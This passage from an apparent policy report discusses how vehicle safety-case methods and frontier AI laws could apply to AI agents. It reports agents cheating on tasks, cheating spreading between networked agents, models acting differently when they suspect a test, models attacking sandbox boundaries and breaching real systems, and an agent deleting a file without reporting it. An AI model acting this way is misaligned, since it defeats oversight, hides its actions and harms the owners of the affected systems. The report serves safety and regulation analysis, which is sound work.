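The amount of testing needed is less of an obstacle for agents than for cars, because a company can run many copies of an agent in a laboratory without releasing it. If each run took ten hours, a thousand copies would finish 30,000 runs in under two weeks, with no change to the model in the meantime.

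The limit would need a justification, because an agent service that handled a million tasks a day could stay just within it and still cheat about 100 times daily. Only some cheating would cause harm, just as only some of the detector's lapses in the low-sun example injure anyone. If one cheat in 500 caused serious damage, a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean one damaging run in 62,500. The one-in-500 figure is invented, though, and the real fraction would depend heavily on what the agent could reach.

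### Runs that influence one another

The formula assumes that runs are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) tested this among agents that could see one another's work, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

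If 30,000 runs came from such networks, a cautious statistician would treat them as about 117 independent tests, one for each network. If no cheating were found in any network, the tests would support only a claim that fewer than one network in 39 contains a cheat. Testing each agent separately would make the tests independent again, but the results wouldn't apply to a customer who uses agents in teams.

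Decisions within a single run may also be correlated. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the moment it backed away from a real company, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance in each stretch of ten actions, it would have a 94% chance of backing away within 500 actions. If the decisions were closely correlated, it might never back away. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

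### Unrepresentative tasks and unnoticed cheats

A system with a low average failure rate can still fail often in particular circumstances. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. Taken at face value, that result would satisfy the limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Yet when a simulation recreated the conditions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. The two figures measure different things, and the automated tester in the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Even so, the gap resembles the case of a pedestrian detector that performs very well on average but misses construction workers.

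Cheating rates also vary with the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest, although four models cheated more when told not to. A developer could therefore lower the measured rate by testing with a stern warning that few customers would use.

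A run counts as clean if nobody detects a cheat, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspectors and language models can be unreliable at spotting one. If the checks miss half of all cheats, 30,000 apparently clean runs support only the claim that the model cheats in fewer than 1 in 5,000 runs. Asking the model does not solve the problem, because UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Efroni plants opportunities to cheat so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This gives a reliable count of cheating through the planted opportunities, though a model may also find others.

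### When a model suspects a test

An agent can look for signs that it is in a test and may change its behaviour if it finds them, whereas a pedestrian detector processes an image the same way on a test track and on a street.

The change can make a model look worse. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 31% and 33% may therefore overstate how often these models would take such actions in systems they believed were real. This is only partly reassuring, since Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated.

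A model may also behave better when it suspects a test, which is more dangerous for a safety case. If an agent never cheats when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 99% of the 30,000 runs, only the other 300 runs are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. If it cheated in none of those 300, testers could claim only that it cheats in fewer than 1 in 100 runs, which is a hundred times weaker than the intended claim. They would also have to know which 300 runs to count, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

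Forkast reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often misjudged the purpose of tests run by Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception. In samples where the model tried to work out what a test was for, it was completely wrong about 70% of the time. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the model may have been responding to a different test from the one Apollo was running.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This serves the same purpose as AMLAS's separate verification data, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested, even on items it has never seen. Records of real use are less vulnerable to this problem, as long as the monitoring is good enough to find the failures. But developers only get these records after release, so they cannot replace the evidence needed beforehand.

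### Operating domains for narrow agents

These difficulties are greatest for an agent that can take on any task with any tool, and many companies need a much narrower one. An operating domain also doesn't have to be physical. Hawkins and colleagues describe software that looks for tumours in medical images but is suitable only for patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85, because of gaps in its training data.

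A company could define a similar domain for an agent that processes invoices. The table compares a hypothetical domain for such an agent with the limits on Uber's test cars.

| Limit | Uber's test cars | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Place** | Routes that Uber had mapped | One mailbox and one accounts system |
| **Conditions** | No heavy rain or snow | Invoices from suppliers already on file |
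| **Size of action** | Up to 45 mph | Payments of up to £500 |
| **Human role** | Operator watches the road | Clerk approves any change of bank details |

With these limits, the frameworks become much easier to use. Engineers can list the agent's decisions for SACE, define what counts as an error for AMLAS and collect invoices typical of the company's own work. Access controls can block access to other systems and prevent larger payments, so the agent does not have to recognise every limit itself.

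Anthropic's incidents partly support this approach. The company believes none would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But the tests were meant to be narrow deployments, and a configuration error breached their boundary. A safety case would need evidence that the controls work, and a separate argument about what the agent does if they fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in another test, by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

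Unlike a car, which does not try to leave its ODD, an agent may also try to exceed its limits. Anthropic gave its models coding and data tasks that they could not complete without testing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The last result is encouraging, but engineers should still assume that an agent may attack the boundary, and do security testing as well as the checks in SACE.

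Access controls also do not prevent harm within the permitted area. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. The agent had the access it needed for the task, so a boundary around the store would not have protected the file. The invoice agent could likewise pay the same £400 bill twice without leaving its domain.

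## What a regulator of frontier AI agents could adopt

By late 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all had laws covering the most capable AI models. The documents these laws require could form part of a safety case, but each law lets the company that trained the model decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Frontier AI law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they meet those duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Under the chapter, these companies must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear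 weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company defines its own risk tiers and justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable.

*The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, explains that the company sends this analysis to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report before release. The company must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

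California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no specific standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage these risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

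SB 53 doesn't require an outside review. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without one, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act's frameworks, transparency reports and definition of catastrophic risk are the same as California's. The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might be able to add more detailed requirements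 without a new act.

Illinois's act is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the engrossed bill, an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer with undemanding thresholds could pass.

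The figure of 50 deaths determines which risks the state laws cover. It doesn't set a maximum probability for such an event, so it is not an acceptance criterion.

The state laws also regulate whoever trains the model. Under the Illinois text, a company that builds an agent on someone else's model and connects it to a hospital's records has no duties unless it does enough training itself to count as a frontier developer. The vehicle frameworks make someone responsible for the whole system in its environment. This matters for agents because much of the danger depends on the tools and permissions chosen by the company that builds the agent.

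### Four things to borrow

A regulator could fill these gaps with parts of the vehicle frameworks. The table judges four of them.

| | Can a regulator check it? | Does it survive frequent updates? | Does it cover misuse and very large harms? | Cost to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List of topics, as in UL 4600** | Missing topics are obvious, weak answers less so | The list does, but some answers will need revising | Only if the list includes them | Moderate, if simple agents can skip most items |
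| **Numerical targets, as in ISO 21448** | Yes, for narrow tasks | No, each version needs new tests | Poorly | High |
| **Argument patterns, as in AMLAS and SACE** | Partly, by tracing claims to evidence | Yes, if the evidence records the model version | Only a few patterns exist | High, unless suppliers share their evidence |
| **Audited management system with reporting, as in the UN regulation** | Yes, through audits and records | Yes, but the new model still needs testing | Misuse, yes; very large harms only through early warnings | High fixed cost, unless they are exempt |

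#### A list of topics

The Illinois bill already lists ten subjects for a developer's framework, including cybersecurity, governance and the use of outside assessors. These are subjects for company policy, whereas UL 4600's prompts describe specific situations that engineers may have overlooked. Anthropic's incidents suggest several for agents:

- What does the agent do when it cannot finish a task within its permissions?
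- Does it have a way to abandon a broken task?
- What happens if the network is not isolated as the instructions say?
- Can the agent's written reasoning mislead the monitor?

A regulator could write such a list quickly and add to it after each incident. Misuse would need its own items, since UL 4600 requires little on security beyond a plan. Grading the items would keep costs down. The maker of an agent that only sorts invoices could explain in a sentence why an item about weapons does not apply, while the developer of the underlying model would have to address it in full.

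#### Numerical targets

Targets work best for narrow agents whose errors are easy to count, such as payments to the wrong supplier. For a general agent, showing a cheating rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without cheating, and the result would still be doubtful if the agent identified the runs as a likely test. At $2 a run, a full test would cost $60,000, and a company that repeated it after monthly updates would spend $720,000 a year. A large developer could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to.

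This kind of testing cannot show that very large harms are rare enough. Suppose a government would tolerate one catastrophe per 1,000 years from all the agents in use. Showing with 95% confidence that the agents meet that limit would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, by the formula used for test driving. ISO 21448 shortens testing by counting smaller lapses and multiplying by the fraction that end in harm. Nobody has data on that fraction for catastrophes, and in cases of misuse an attacker would try to increase it.

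#### Argument patterns

A regulator could publish an argument pattern for a claim that would need to be made about nearly every agent, such as "the agent does not affect systems outside its permissions". One branch would cover the access controls, another would cover the agent's behaviour if those controls fail, and a third would cover monitoring.

After an update, reviewers could see which evidence came from the old model. They would still have to judge the quality of the evidence, because a completed pattern can contain a mistake like the mismatched limits in SMIRK's safety case. Patterns for misuse are less mature, since the cyber template's inability argument no longer works for the most capable models.

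The burden would fall heavily on companies that build on another developer's model, because they cannot supply evidence about its training. A regulator could require the model's developer to give business customers a safety case for the model and notify them of any changes to the model.

#### An audited management system with reporting

An audited management system is the closest of the four to existing law, because the state frameworks and the Illinois audit already cover company processes. It also works well for updates, since the same processes apply to each new model, but the regulator would still need new test results. Under the UN scheme, an authority also assesses the safety case, and the state laws have no equivalent.

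Small developers would struggle most with the fixed costs. A $500,000 audit would cost a company with $5 million in annual revenue 10% of that revenue. The Illinois text applies the framework and audit requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which would spend less than 0.1% of it on the same audit. Smaller companies that train frontier models still have to publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents.

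### What a reporting duty would have changed in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

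The UN rules on vehicles require prompt notice of critical occurrences and leave broader trends to periodic reports. If a similar rule for agents had treated any unauthorised entry into an outside system as critical, the report could have been due within, say, 72 hours of OpenAI learning of the breach. The government waited between nine weeks and four months after the breach itself. But if the rule had copied the vehicle thresholds, which concern injuries and towed cars, a data breach with minor effects could have waited for the next periodic report.

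The American state laws have a similar gap. SB 53 covers loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, while the Illinois text covers it only if it causes death or bodily injury. Both also cover some cases of a model evading its developer's controls, but an agent can break into someone else's system without evading those controls. The EU's five-day deadline might have applied if the breach counted as serious, though the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels.

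The UN duty also requires the manufacturer to report to the authority. A report about the Medicare breach might have reached an American or European regulator within days and still taken weeks to reach the Australian government. A rule for agents should therefore require the developer to tell the owner of the affected system directly. The owner can check its logs, close the security gap and warn anyone whose data the agent accessed.

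A reporting deadline would not have helped until OpenAI knew what its agent had done. How soon a company finds out depends on its monitoring, which an audit of the management system could examine. Reporting minor breaches would also give regulators early warning of larger harms, much as near misses do on the road. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), likewise concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

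### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The two companies have begun admitting outside reviewers without being legally required to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

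In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These terms are better than in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

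In some respects these arrangements go beyond UL 4600, which accepts an assessor employed by the developer and does not require anyone to publish the assessment. But a UL 4600 assessor reviews a complete safety case, and the company cannot claim conformance if the assessor rejects it. The embedded assessors have no comparable decision to make under their agreements.

An assessor's right to publish can also exclude much of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could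 not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

A regulator with confidential access could check such evidence without revealing it to competitors. The Illinois text gives auditors the unredacted material but lets the developer redact the report that officials receive, which makes it harder for the state to check the auditor's work.

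Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority is the most serious, because an assessor who could lose access may hesitate to publish a damaging finding. It is also the easiest for a legislature to fix, by making access a legal right.

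Payment creates another conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. The Illinois text allows a developer to pay its auditor but bans payment that depends on the result, and bars either from having a financial interest in the other. UL 4600's rules would not help with this conflict because they allow in-house assessors.

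### The case against borrowing

There is no agreed list of hazards for agents. The EU's four categories are broad, and the American laws concentrate on catastrophes, so none of them would lead a developer to consider an agent that deletes another team's file. UL 4600's list was also incomplete when UL first published it, and incident reports could help a list for agents grow in the same way. However, new tasks and tools will keep creating hazards that nobody has listed, so a complete set of answers to the list would be weaker evidence of safety for a general-purpose agent than for a delivery truck on a fixed route.

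Regulators of AI agents also have no counterpart to the UN regulation's competent and careful driver. Suppose a clerk who handles 50 tasks a day misuses a system once in 100,000 tasks, or about once in eight years. An agent service with the same rate that handled a million tasks a day would misuse a system ten times a day. The 20,000 clerks needed for the same work would cause as many incidents, but those incidents would be largely unrelated. Copies of one model could all make the same mistake on the same day, so matching the human average would not be enough.

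A human comparison can still justify fixed rules. A careful contractor does not break into a company without authorisation, just as a careful driver does not pass a stopped school bus. A regulator can prohibit such conduct without calculating how often people do it.

Qualified reviewers are scarce, and many have worked with the companies or may soon work for them. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the field's independence, so hiring more people would solve only part of the problem.

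California is trying to build up the auditing profession. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes two laws signed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover independent verification organisations and a registry of auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the registry is due in January 2029. That is a year after audits would begin under the Illinois text. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they could give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards are still developing. Companies that had to satisfy several regimes would also need more time from the same few reviewers.

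Paper compliance may be the hardest of these problems to prevent. A company could give polished answers to every listed question, complete every pattern and pass an audit of its processes, then release a reckless agent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which laid the groundwork for SB 53, warned that transparency alone was not enough and pointed to the tobacco industry's record of distorting evidence. Reviewers can make paper compliance harder by running tests the developer has not seen and by comparing the safety case with incident records. If the developer claims in its safety case that an agent stays within its permissions, one breach like the Australian one should reopen the case.

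### Capability thresholds and licensing

Some people would regulate models according to what they can do. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported California's auditing laws and called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Under this approach, the strictest duties would begin when tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with biological weapons. This would concentrate effort on very large harms and spare small developers those duties if their models lacked such abilities.

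Capability is a poor guide to how an agent will behave, though. In Anthropic's simulation of its incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more than twice as often as Mythos 5.1. The newer model is presumably no less capable, so a capability threshold would treat the two alike. A regulator can use a threshold to decide who must write a safety case, but someone still has to judge whether the agent is safe enough for a particular use. Governor Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed a broader California bill in 2024, saying that rules based on a model's size ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

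Others want the government to be able to refuse a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let federal officials block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The argument for this power to block releases is strongest for irreversible harms, because a report after release would come too late. The UN regulation already gives authorities this power over cars through type approval.

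*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, favors starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues write that acting early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. A supporter of licensing could reply that agents have already broken into real systems, and that waiting for a catastrophe to provide the evidence would allow too much harm.

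A licensing office would face the same shortage of reviewers and would still need an acceptance criterion to justify a refusal. It might also intervene too late if licences covered only public release. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, and one of them did so before any release. A licence would have to cover testing and internal use to prevent such cases, and officials would need access to the company during development.
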